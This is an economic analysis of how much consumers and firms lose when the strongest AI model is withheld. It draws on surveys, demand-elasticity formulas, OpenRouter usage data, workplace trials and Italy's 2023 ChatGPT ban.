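To estimate the efficiency gain from these changes, Blank and colleagues used a model of how households divide their time. Rainy weather keeps people indoors and online, so they used rainfall to see where extra browsing time goes. When total time rises by 1 percent, productive browsing rises by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent, a ratio of 0.68. In logarithms, leisure browsing rose by 1.51 among households that adopted ChatGPT, so productive browsing should have risen by 0.68 × 1.51, or about 1.02. It rose by only 0.01. Blank and colleagues attribute the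 difference of 1.01 to households finishing productive tasks faster, which implies an efficiency gain of about 175 percent (e^1.01 ≈ 2.75). If ChatGPT also makes leisure browsing somewhat more efficient, the gain falls to 76 percent. Their preferred range is 76 to 176 percent.

Time freed at home is good evidence that AI tools are worth something to people who pay nothing for them. The size of the gain is much less certain:

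- The preferred range depends on a parameter for how quickly extra time online loses its value. At other values that the researchers consider possible, the gain is between 1 and 34 percent.
- The published percentages are scaled. The model's gain in efficiency, δ, enters them as (1 + δ) raised to a power below 1. Undoing that for the 176 percent figure, with the lowest value of the parameter, has households completing productive tasks about 24 times as fast, which is hard to believe as an average.
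- The 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing is itself imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1-fold to 18-fold.
- The records leave out phones, and they end in 2024.

The study also gives no dollar value. Calculating one would require the number of hours saved and a value for each hour. So the time-use evidence supports the claim that surplus exists but can't show whether $172 billion is the right amount.

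### Which uses people value

A restriction often removes some abilities and leaves others, so it helps to know which uses people value. In the Stanford survey, people who use AI for technical help, finding information or practical guidance value it more than users with similar characteristics who don't. Using it for writing makes no significant difference, perhaps because so many people do it.

Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, studied purposes more directly with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate or choose between products whose features vary at random, to show how much each feature matters. The 1,989 US respondents considered AI for administrative tasks, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Practical uses ranked highest and romance lowest. Making the product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, which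 suggests that a lower price doesn't remove the embarrassment of using AI for them. Respondents also believed that other people wanted these products more than they did themselves, and the gap was widest for the least popular purposes. Ash and colleagues interpret this as evidence that stigma makes people understate their own demand. After correcting for it, they estimate that a free romantic companion has a positive consumer surplus.

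This correction matters little for most 2026 restrictions, because developers withheld abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Few people would be embarrassed to admit wanting these abilities, and hardly any ordinary consumers would notice their absence.

### When surplus misleads

A person's valuation of a product normally measures how much better off it makes her. The measure fails when other people's use of the product harms those who don't have it. She may then pay to keep up with the users and still wish that nobody had it. Economists who study this call it a product-market trap.

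The best-known example comes from an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors on social media. According to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, US college students valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 on average when everyone else stayed on it, and at $39 when there were fewer other users. When the researchers asked about removing a platform for everyone, users would pay an average of $24 to eliminate TikTok and $6 to eliminate Instagram, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. The usual survey question would have shown a large benefit from TikTok, even though its users would pay to eliminate it.

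AI tools fit this pattern only in part. A chatbot is useful to someone whose friends don't use one, so people have less reason to join just because others have. But competition can still give them a reason. In the experiment with parents, Bursztyn and colleagues found that bids rose by more than 60 percent when the assumed share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20 to 80 percent. Some parents also read that students with unrestricted AI later scored almost 20 percent worse on tests taken without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but did not lower their bids. It also raised the share who would prefer a world where no student used AI from 44 to 57 percent.

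The Stanford question describes one person going without AI while everyone else keeps it, but withholding a model from the general public also denies it to her classmates and competitors. Where people want the model mainly to keep pace with others, the sum of individual valuations overstates the loss and could have the wrong sign. Where her rivals still have access, the individual valuation is much closer to her loss. The fitted curve can't produce a negative value because its formula has everyone refusing as the offer approaches zero, which rules out a user who would be glad to be without AI.

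Habits can also inflate demand, so people can get less from a product than their use suggests. In a social media experiment that The Hamilton Project describes, participants who were paid to cut their use kept it lower after the payments stopped. When the researchers offered others a tool for setting daily limits, 89 percent used it, and they were willing to pay to keep it.

There is little evidence of this kind for AI. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for 14 days became slightly less lonely than those who gave it up for one day, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the difference lasted at least two weeks afterwards. They also met more people in person, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. But their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. They said they used AI less in the following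 weeks, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups. An analyst might deduct something for lost company, but these results are no reason to treat chatbots in general as a trap.

### A value for all tools at once

The main limit of the Stanford figures is that they value all AI tools together. A total of $172 billion a year is about $470 million a day, or almost $9 billion over the 19 days in June when nobody could use Fable 5. That would be the loss if every AI tool in the country had been unavailable. The figure is too high for Fable 5 alone, because people still had Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT and Gemini, and most of them had never used Fable 5.

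Two survey results suggest that consumers would lose less if one model were withheld than if they lost access to all AI tools. People who use several AI tools don't value AI significantly more than people who use one, and valuations don't differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

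## The value of the strongest model over the next best one

A user who is denied the strongest model loses little if a close substitute is still available. Surveys have mostly asked people to imagine losing every AI tool at once, so they can't measure the loss of a single model. Purchase data is more useful for this, because people who pay for the strongest model do so while its rivals are on sale. The calculation needs the model's revenue, which its developer knows, and a measure of how quickly buyers leave when its price rises. That response is very hard to measure, and plausible values for it can change the answer by a factor of 20.

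### Why the demand curve is already net of substitutes

The user in the earlier example values the strongest model at $50 a month and pays $20. The next-best model would give her a surplus of $25, so she would switch to it if the price of the strongest model rose above $25. When the developer withdraws the strongest model, she loses $5 a month, the difference between that $25 price and the $20 she pays. The analyst doesn't have to subtract the value of the next-best model, because the price at which she would switch already reflects it.

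If no rival were on sale, she would stay until the price reached $50, and the same method would give $30, which is her loss from having no AI model at all. An analyst therefore needs the demand curve for the withheld model alone, with its rivals on sale at their usual prices. For its users, withdrawing the model is equivalent to raising its price until nobody buys, so their loss is the area under the curve between the actual price and that higher price. Hausman's estimate for cellular telephones uses the same idea.

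The method holds rivals' prices fixed, so it leaves out any price rise that follows the withdrawal.

### Two formulas and a factor of 22

Price elasticity, e, is the percentage fall in quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Suppose e is the same at every price. If buyers take q₀ units at today's price p₀, they take q₀(p/p₀)⁻ᵉ units at a higher price p. Adding up the area above today's price gives

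surplus = ∫ q₀(p/p₀)⁻ᵉ dp, from p₀ to infinity, = p₀q₀/(e − 1) = revenue/(e − 1)

The formula works only when e is above 1. At 1 or below, so many buyers remain at very high prices that the area is infinite.

The cautious alternative is a straight line, on which each extra dollar of price drives away the same number of purchases. Sales reach zero at a price of p₀(1 + 1/e). The surplus is then a triangle with base q₀ and height p₀/e:

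surplus = revenue/(2e)

| Elasticity | Surplus, constant elasticity | Surplus, straight line | Price at which sales reach zero on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 × revenue | 0.45 × revenue | 1.9 × today's price |
| 2 | 1 × revenue | 0.25 × revenue | 1.5 × today's price |
| 4 | 0.33 × revenue | 0.125 × revenue | 1.25 × today's price |

For a model that would have earned $100 million during a closure, one formula gives a loss of $1 billion and the other $45 million if the elasticity is 1.1. The estimates are much closer at an elasticity of 4, at $33 million and $12.5 million.

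The $1 billion estimate is not believable. With a constant elasticity of 1.1, half of the surplus comes from purchases that people would still make at more than 1,000 times today's price. For Fable 5, that would mean customers paying over $10,000 per million input tokens while GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale for $5. A straight-line demand curve is safer. It usually understates the loss, because on most demand curves a few keen buyers hold on and sales fall more slowly as the price rises. But if most customers are like the user in the example and all leave at about $25, sales will hardly respond to a small price rise, the measured elasticity will be near zero, and even the straight line will overstate the loss.

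A seller's profit margin gives a rough check on e. If a company sets its price to maximise profit, its margin is 1/e of the price. The developer in the example charges $20 and spends $8 on computing, a margin of 60 percent, so e would be about 1.67. The straight-line formula then gives a loss of $6 per user, compared with a true loss of $5. The check fails if the company keeps its price low to win customers, or if it can't serve everyone who wants to buy.

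### The logit model and its trouble with close rivals

Economists often estimate demand for all the products in a market together. The usual starting point is the logit model, in which each buyer picks the option with the highest value to her. That value is the option's quality, minus its price multiplied by a sensitivity a, plus a random term for personal taste. If V is the value of an option before the random term, its market share is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all options, including buying nothing. The average surplus per buyer, up to a constant, is the logarithm of that same sum divided by a. Removing a model with share s shrinks the sum by the fraction s, so

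loss per buyer = −ln(1 − s)/a

Suppose the strongest model has 20 percent of buyers and a is 0.1 per dollar. The loss is 0.223/0.1, or $2.23 a month, averaged over everyone in the market, including the 80 percent who chose something else. Averaged over only the people who used the model, it is about $11 each. Multiplying $11 by the number of people in the whole market would overstate the total loss fivefold.

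The weak point of plain logit is its random term, which treats a buyer's taste for each model as unrelated to her taste for any other. When a model disappears, its users therefore divide among the remaining options in proportion to their shares. For example, if two identical models each have 30 percent of the market and a cheap, weaker model has 40 percent, withdrawing one of the identical models should move all its users to the other at no loss. Logit instead predicts that 57 percent of them will move to the cheap model, and it puts the loss at 0.357/a per buyer. This is a serious fault when estimating the loss from withholding a frontier model, because that loss depends most on the closest rivals.

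A nested logit model reduces the error by putting similar models into groups. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how alike a buyer's tastes are within a group. If the group has market share g and the withdrawn model has share w of the group, then

loss per buyer = −ln(1 − g[1 − (1 − w)^(1−σ)])/a

When σ is 0, this is plain logit. With the twins in one group and σ at 0.78, the loss falls to 0.089/a, a quarter of the earlier figure, and the loss approaches zero as σ approaches 1.

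The value 0.78 comes from Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface, so switching is easy and usage is public. Lisk followed 53 models over 27 weeks to February 2026, with open-weight models in one group and closed models in the other. When one product's price rose by 1 percent, usage of another product in the same group rose by 0.126 percent on average, while usage of a product in the other group rose by only 0.008 percent.

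So when a developer withdraws a closed model, most of its users will probably move to another closed model. An open-weight model with the same test scores may not adequately replace it for many of them, which weakens the earlier assumption that the loss ends when such a model arrives. However, dividing models into only closed and open-weight groups is coarse, and Lisk did not test whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are closer substitutes for each other than for the companies' cheap ones.

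### What token sales show about price

The ideal evidence would be a series of price changes for one frontier model, but closed models rarely change price. Lisk found that only about 0.02 percent of the variation in prices came from individual models changing price over time, so he combined models into products, such as one company's flagships. The average price of such a product can fall when users switch to a cheaper model within it, even if no model's price changes.

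His elasticity for these combined products was 0.78, but it depends on how much AI use he assumed happens outside the platform. When he set the total market at 1.5 times the usage he observed instead of 2 times, the elasticity rose to 1.10. With the constant-elasticity formula, this change reduces the estimated loss from infinity to ten times revenue. With the straight-line formula, the loss falls only from 0.64 to 0.45 times revenue. An elasticity below 1 is also suspicious because a company facing it could raise its price, sell less and earn more.

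The best-known estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses price differences among the many companies that host the same open-weight model. Its preferred regression compares hosts of the same model on the same day and controls for lasting differences between hosts. With 32,539 daily observations, it gives a price elasticity of 1.11 (standard error 0.22), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

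The elasticity of 1.11 measures how customers choose between hosts of the same model, though it is often used as the price sensitivity of demand for AI. Customers who leave one host can get the same model from another, so demand for the model as a whole should respond less to price, and total demand for AI less still. Part of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses hosts for some requests partly on price. Putting 1.11 into the constant-elasticity formula for a withheld closed model would give a loss of nine times revenue, based on evidence that has little to do with that model. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis later published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and its abstract kept the findings on prices and competition but did not mention an elasticity.

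Short-run estimates like these overstate the loss from a long restriction. In the first weeks after a model disappears, a firm may still have prompts, tests and staff habits built around it. Demirer and colleagues found in data from Microsoft's cloud service that about half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others did more than 90 percent of their work on one. Over a year, a firm can test alternatives and rewrite its software, and rivals release better models, so demand for any one model becomes more elastic. If e rises from 2 to 4, the straight-line loss falls from 0.25 to 0.125 times revenue.

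Some users adapt more slowly than others. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage and found that certain early users stay with a model far longer than later arrivals, which they attribute to a close fit between the model and the task. A long-run elasticity estimated from average customers would understate these users' loss.

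The revenue being multiplied also changes over time. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms take time to decide whether to use AI at all, so a year-long restriction may shut out customers who had not yet started buying when it began. An estimate based only on the first month's revenue would miss them.

### How much of the market uses the strongest models

Most AI use is on models below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues ranked OpenRouter's tokens by the score of the model that processed them on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, scaled from 0 to 1. In December 2025, the median token went through a model that scored 0.44, and the token at the 90th percentile went through one that scored about 0.6. The best model available scored above 0.7. If it had disappeared that month, at least nine tokens in ten would have gone through the same models as before.

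Programming came closest to the frontier, with an average score of 0.51, followed by science at 0.47. Trivia averaged 0.37 and translation 0.32. Programming was also the largest use, at nearly half of recent tokens, though OpenRouter's customers lean heavily toward software and start-ups.

These figures fit the survey evidence that consumers don't care much which AI tool they have, but the loss from withholding a frontier model could still be large. The most expensive tokens may be used for the most valuable work, and a token count treats a translated menu the same as a security audit of equal length. A programmer who uses the best model only for the hardest tenth of her tasks could lose more value without it than she gets from the other nine tenths.

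Average prices paid don't settle the question either. Users paid about $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.16 for legal work. Demirer and colleagues interpret such gaps as differences in willingness to pay for quality. But a price shows only that a token was worth at least that much to the user. Users may value legal work highly but pay little because a cheap model does it well.

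### Launches as withdrawals in reverse

Launches of new models also provide evidence, since a launch is roughly the reverse of a withdrawal. If most users of a new model came from an older one, they would probably go back to it after a withdrawal. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines three launches on OpenRouter in early 2025.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while usage of other companies' models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues later found that the fall in usage of the old model nearly matched the rise in usage of the new one. For these users, the next-best model was the previous Claude, so the incremental surplus from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the value of its improvements over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

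Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not a frontier model. It was soon used more than any of the comparison models, yet none of them lost users. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model, also gained users without an obvious drop elsewhere. However, Demirer and colleagues, who had more data, found that growth in DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 flattened as use of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose.

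Withholding a model that expands the market does not necessarily do more harm than withholding one that draws users from older models, even though the new users would have nothing to go back to. A developer who started using AI only when Gemini 2.0 Flash arrived may have found it barely worth the price, so she would lose almost nothing without it. A programmer who moved from one Claude model to the next might gain hours a week. Launch studies show where users would go if a model were withheld, but an analyst also needs dollar values to estimate the loss.

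The evidence also covers only one marketplace, OpenRouter. Some of the apparent expansion could come from people who already used Google's models elsewhere and moved to OpenRouter. Fradkin has to assume that a launch doesn't cause such moves. He also found that popular coding and chat applications use several models at once, which should make the withdrawal of one less disruptive.

### Votes instead of purchases

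Most consumers pay nothing for AI models, so their purchases can't show how much they value one model over another, but votes can show part of it. On the public website LMArena (now called Arena), users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses about 85,000 of these comparisons to estimate how much users value an answer's length, readability, tone and layout, and the model's benchmark scores, allowing tastes to vary by person and by request. It then calculates the surplus from the models on the market in July 2024 and in July 2025.

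Surplus per user rose by 38 percent assuming people choose the best model for each request, and by 54 percent assuming they stick with one company. Improvements in intelligence accounted for 61 percent of the gain on average and 71 percent of the gain in coding. Almost half of the gain in practical advice came from qualities such as tone and formatting. A user who only wants advice and can't access a smarter model could therefore recover some of the loss by using a weaker model with better tone or formatting.

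Caoui estimates that a year of progress by all developers combined is worth $37 to $53 per user per month. The loss from withholding one model, which may be only a month or two ahead of its rivals, should be a small fraction of that.

The dollar figures are weaker than the percentages because LMArena is free, so its votes don't show how much users would pay. Caoui converts to dollars using a survey estimate that the average US user got $98 of value a month in 2024. At his growth rates, that would have risen to between $135 and $151 by July 2025, but the Stanford survey that month also found a mean of $98. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable. It is also possible that people prefer better answers in a side-by-side comparison but don't value the service much more.

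Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used similar votes to study how much users' tastes differ. They simulated users who each had to choose one of ten models for everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average user, but 53 percent of the simulated users were better off with another. If the top-ranked model is withheld, only the users who would have chosen it lose, and a ranking by average score doesn't identify them.

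Excluded users can also get more out of the model they still have. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a user's preferences, they estimate that its new answer beat its original one 68 percent of the time. Choosing the best of all ten models' answers for each request and user did slightly worse, winning 65 percent of the time. These gains were mostly in style, for models now well behind the frontier, so they are weak evidence about a model that can finish a programming task its rivals can't. Fradkin and colleagues report win rates and logits, the units in which the logit model measures value. Converting these into dollars requires an estimate of price sensitivity, a.

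### Removing one model at a time

Another approach ignores preferences and measures how much more a task would cost without a particular model. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's cost-of-pass as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds, so a model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right one time in four has a cost-of-pass of 8 cents. For each problem, the researchers took the cheapest option among ten models and a human expert. They removed each model in turn and measured how much of the saving disappeared.

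The ten models came out between May 2024 and January 2025, and the six sets of problems ranged from adding two-digit numbers to competition mathematics. In 47 of the 60 combinations of model and problem set, the model lowered the cost by less than 1 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, an OpenAI model, made no difference on any set. But some reductions were large. On problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, o1 lowered the cost by 24.8 percent, so removing it would have raised the cost by a third.

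Removing several models at once had a much greater effect. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, together lowered the cost of AIME problems by 81 percent, so each correct answer would have cost more than five times as much without them. Their separate contributions add up to only 31 percent, because if one were removed, the others could largely replace it. As noted earlier, adding separate estimates can therefore understate the loss when a government restricts several companies' models together.

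All ten models have since been superseded, and the problems were short questions with known answers. Frontier models in 2026 differ most on long programming jobs and on finding and exploiting software flaws. The closest recent equivalent is Anthropic's June test, in which three weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but it covered only one task.

Cost-of-pass also assumes that checking an answer costs nothing, which favours weak, cheap models. Erol and colleagues show this with a model instructed to guess at random on multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was a small fraction of a cent, compared with about $8 for the best real model, because the calculation lets it keep guessing until it is right. These guesses are worthless to a user who can't tell which one is right. When work is expensive to check, such as a legal opinion or a large change to a program,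 a model that is right the first time is worth more than cost-of-pass can measure.

### What a price premium reveals

The simplest market evidence is that some people pay extra for the strongest model when a cheaper one is available. From 9 July, developers could buy both Fable 5 and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol. At list prices, a job that used a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens on either model would cost $15 on Fable and $8 on Sol. A developer who knew both models and still chose Fable must have expected it to be worth at least $7 more on that job.

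The $7 premium is a lower bound on the difference in value, but she would save that money if Fable were withdrawn. Her loss is therefore the value she gets beyond the premium, which can't be determined from the price. The total loss is at least the premium minus the extra cost of running the stronger model. In the earlier example with one user, the premium was $5 a month and the extra computing cost was $2, so the bound is $3. The true total was $8, and the $5 difference was the user's loss.

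A model can add value even when its premium is zero. Demirer and colleagues found that a new closed model often launches at about the price of the one it replaces, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost nearly the same. Users still moved to the newer model, so it was worth more to them.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how large a premium should be. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test without extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Fradkin found that Claude still kept more users on OpenRouter. Caoui cites other research in which OpenRouter customers stayed with closed models even when open ones were cheaper and performed better.

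Such behaviour could raise or lower the estimated loss, depending on its cause. Claude may have had strengths that the test missed, in which case its users would lose more from a withdrawal than the scores suggest. Or users may have stayed out of habit, or because their coding tools worked best with Claude, and would recover most of their initial loss after switching. Data on prices and usage can't easily separate these explanations, but researchers can do so after a forced withdrawal by observing how many users return once the model is available again.

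Another problem with comparing Claude and Gemini is that Fradkin mostly observed a free trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro with limits on use, so its low usage partly reflected those limits. Limits also affect estimates for the 2026 models, since Anthropic was short of computing capacity when it launched Fable 5. When a developer limits usage instead of raising the price, some customers would buy more at the posted price. Revenue then understates demand, and so does any loss calculated as a multiple of revenue. But withdrawing a model takes away only what the developer could have supplied, so customers who would have been turned away anyway lose nothing.

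A developer short of computing capacity may also ration usage by charging a high price at launch, then cut the price when new data centres open. In that case, the launch premium reflects what the keenest customers would pay for a scarce product. Multiplying it by the sales expected a year later would overstate the lower bound, because the later customers would buy only at a lower price.

There is hardly any observable premium for Mythos Preview. The partners had usage credits from Anthropic, so their early use shows that the model was worth their time but not how much they would have paid for it.

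## Gains at work, measured by trials and by sudden loss of access

A price premium shows that a firm expected to gain something from the strongest model, but not how much. Workplace studies measure the gain directly, in minutes saved or work completed. But most compare workers who have AI with workers who have none, while a worker denied the strongest model can still use the next-best one. Trials that give workers different models come closer to that situation. So do cases in which people suddenly lost a model they had been using. The best studied of these is Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT.

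### From minutes saved to dollars lost

An analyst converts a time saving into money by multiplying a firm's costs by four fractions: the share of work that AI can help with, the fraction of time saved on that work, adoption (the share of that work on which staff would actually use the model), and labour's share of costs.

A hypothetical consulting firm spends $10 million a year, 57 percent of it on labour. AI can help with 30 percent of the work, and the people who do half of that work would use the strongest model. Their labour on it costs $855,000 a year. If the strongest model cuts their time by 4 percent compared with the next-best one, the firm loses $34,200 a year without it, or about $1,800 over the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. If the strongest model would have cost the firm $10,000 a year more, the net yearly loss is $24,200. The calculation assumes that staff use the saved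 time productively.

The same arithmetic works for a whole economy because of Hulten's theorem. If the cost of a task falls slightly, total output rises by the task's share of all costs times the fall in its cost. Firms also rearrange their work in response, but this adds almost nothing when the change is small. The theorem therefore suits the small gap between two models better than it suits AI as a whole.

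*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) reaches a low estimate for AI as a whole. It predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) by less than 0.66 percent over ten years, according to the summary in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. The estimate multiplies four inputs. Three of them are the 19.9 percent of tasks exposed to AI, an average saving of 27 percent and a labour share of 0.57, which multiply to about 3.1 percent. The fourth is the share of exposed tasks on which AI pays for itself within the decade, and the total implies that this share is a little over a fifth.

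Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, put newer numbers into the same formula and got 20 percent. Merali assumed that AI pays for itself on every exposed task and replaced the 27 percent with 175 percent, a projected rise in output per hour. But the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worwho produces 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64 percent less time on each task, and using 64 percent lowers the total to about 7 percent. That is still eleven times Acemoglu's estimate, mostly because of the assumption about adoption.

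### Trials of AI against no AI

The early trials found large gains, especially for weaker workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and novices about 34 percent more. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished in about 40 percent less time and did better work.

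Results for software developers vary more. In three company experiments with nearly 5,000 developers, those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found a slowdown instead. The researchers, from the evaluation group METR, had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well and allowed AI on a random selection. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had predicted that AI would make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. The sample is small and the tools date from early 2025, but the result is a good reason not to base a loss estimate on workers' own reports of time saved.

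Later work has not settled the question. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of coding agents, lists field experiments with results ranging from no significant change in completed code contributions to a significant rise. Studies without random assignment may also overstate AI's effect if engineers use it most in weeks when they are busy anyway. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to remove this bias by comparing different weeks for each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, holding coding time constant.

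None of these results measures the loss from withholding a model. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI, 55 with the strongest model and 57 with the next-best one. A trial of the strongest model would show a saving of 45 minutes, but a worker who has to use the next-best model loses two minutes. For the consulting firm, using the 45 percent saving would give a yearly loss of about $385,000 instead of $34,200. Subtracting one trial's result from another's doesn't give the loss either, because the trials differ in their workers and tasks.

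The difference between two models can also be much larger than two minutes if the weaker one fails at the task. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by aleximas, describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants in which those who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities did 19 percentage points worse than those without AI. They seem to have trusted confident wrong answers. A stronger model that got the task right would have turned that loss into a gain, which an average across easy tasks would not show.

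### What a newer model adds

Merali's trial is the most direct evidence on this question. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did a professional task lasting about 26 minutes, such as revising a financial report or analysing a product test. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 AI models or no model. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it 5 or higher out of 7.

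Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, equivalent to roughly 45 percent less time per task. Differences between models were far smaller. A model released a year later cut task time by about a further 8 percent, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. At that rate, a three-month lead saves about 2 percent of task time and a six-month lead about 4 percent, the figure in the consulting example.

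Even 8 percent a year may be too high for the kinds of tasks Merali tested. Merali assigned the group without AI to November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and everyone else to the release date of their model. If the fitted line includes the group without AI, part of its slope comes from the difference between having AI and not having it, and it would slope upward even if all 13 models were equally useful. Merali separately estimated that ten times as much computing in training cut task time by about 6 percent, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

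For other kinds of work, 8 percent may be too low. Participants used the models through a plain chat window with little access to other tools. Each year of progress cut the time spent on analytical and writing tasks by 10.7 percent. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a chart and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8 percent, which Merali could not distinguish from zero. In 2026 the strongest models stand out most on long jobs that they carry out themselves, and the trial provides little evidence about those.

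When Merali had the models do the analytical tasks alone, the average grade on a seven-point scale rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. People working without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. A firm that had to use the next-best model would lose only a little time if its staff rewrite everything, but it would also lose quality if it hands over whole tasks. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so a six-month lead would be worth about 0.2 points on tasks the models do alone.

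Translators seem to gain more from better models. In an earlier trial, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using one of 13 models or no model. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3 percent faster, about twice the effect in the later trial, and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. Losing access to a frontier model might therefore hurt an agency that relies on beginners much more than a company with strong translators.

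Another trial suggests that models of similar overall strength can be useful for different reasons. Schwarcz and co-authors, as Rinehart describes, gave 137 law students six legal tasks and compared a tool that looked up legal sources before answering with an early reasoning model. Both raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent on five of the six tasks. The lookup tool produced fewer invented citations, while the reasoning model gave deeper legal analysis. A lawyer who had to switch from the reasoning model to the lookup tool would keep most of her speed but might have to do more of the analysis herself.

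### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. Hardly anyone expected the ban, and neighbouring countries kept the service, so researchers could compare how activity changed in Italy with how it changed elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Three papers applied this method to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and each reached a different answer.

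Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Those users published a release on about 2.4 percent of days, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity did not change significantly, and neither did any activity of users who listed no organisation. A developer who publishes a release a few days late has also lost much less than half her output.

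The same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more users and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, but Italian users closed almost a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce any output on each of the first two working days of the ban. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down. The economists cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong.

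*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed users throughout the ban and for four weeks afterwards. Coding activity, measured by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Activity among the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

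| Study | GitHub users | Time after the ban | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | 2 working days | Releases down about 50 percent among users with a listed organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 4 working days | No significant overall change |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | 4 weeks | Coding activity down 6.4 percent |

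The two later papers disagree about beginners. The studies' different lengths can't fully explain this, since Bonabi and colleagues found the largest drop, about 8 percent across all users, in the first week. The papers also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much, so a beginner could work on more days and still produce less code. The longer study is the better guide to a restriction that lasts weeks.

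A loss of 6.4 percent over 20 working days is about 1.3 days of work per developer. This is an average over all the Italian users in the study, including those who never used ChatGPT, so the people who relied on it must have lost more. Developers also don't seem to have made up the lost work. If they had only postponed it, their activity would have been about 6 percent above normal in the four weeks after the ban, but it was about the same as before. The time they spent reviewing and discussing other people's code did rise by 9.6 percent, and some of that may have been a backlog.

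### Workarounds and substitutes

Italians began looking for ways around the ban within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, and in use of Tor, a network that does the same. Many companies forbid such tools at work, so the measured loss probably reflects both people who got around the ban and people who couldn't.

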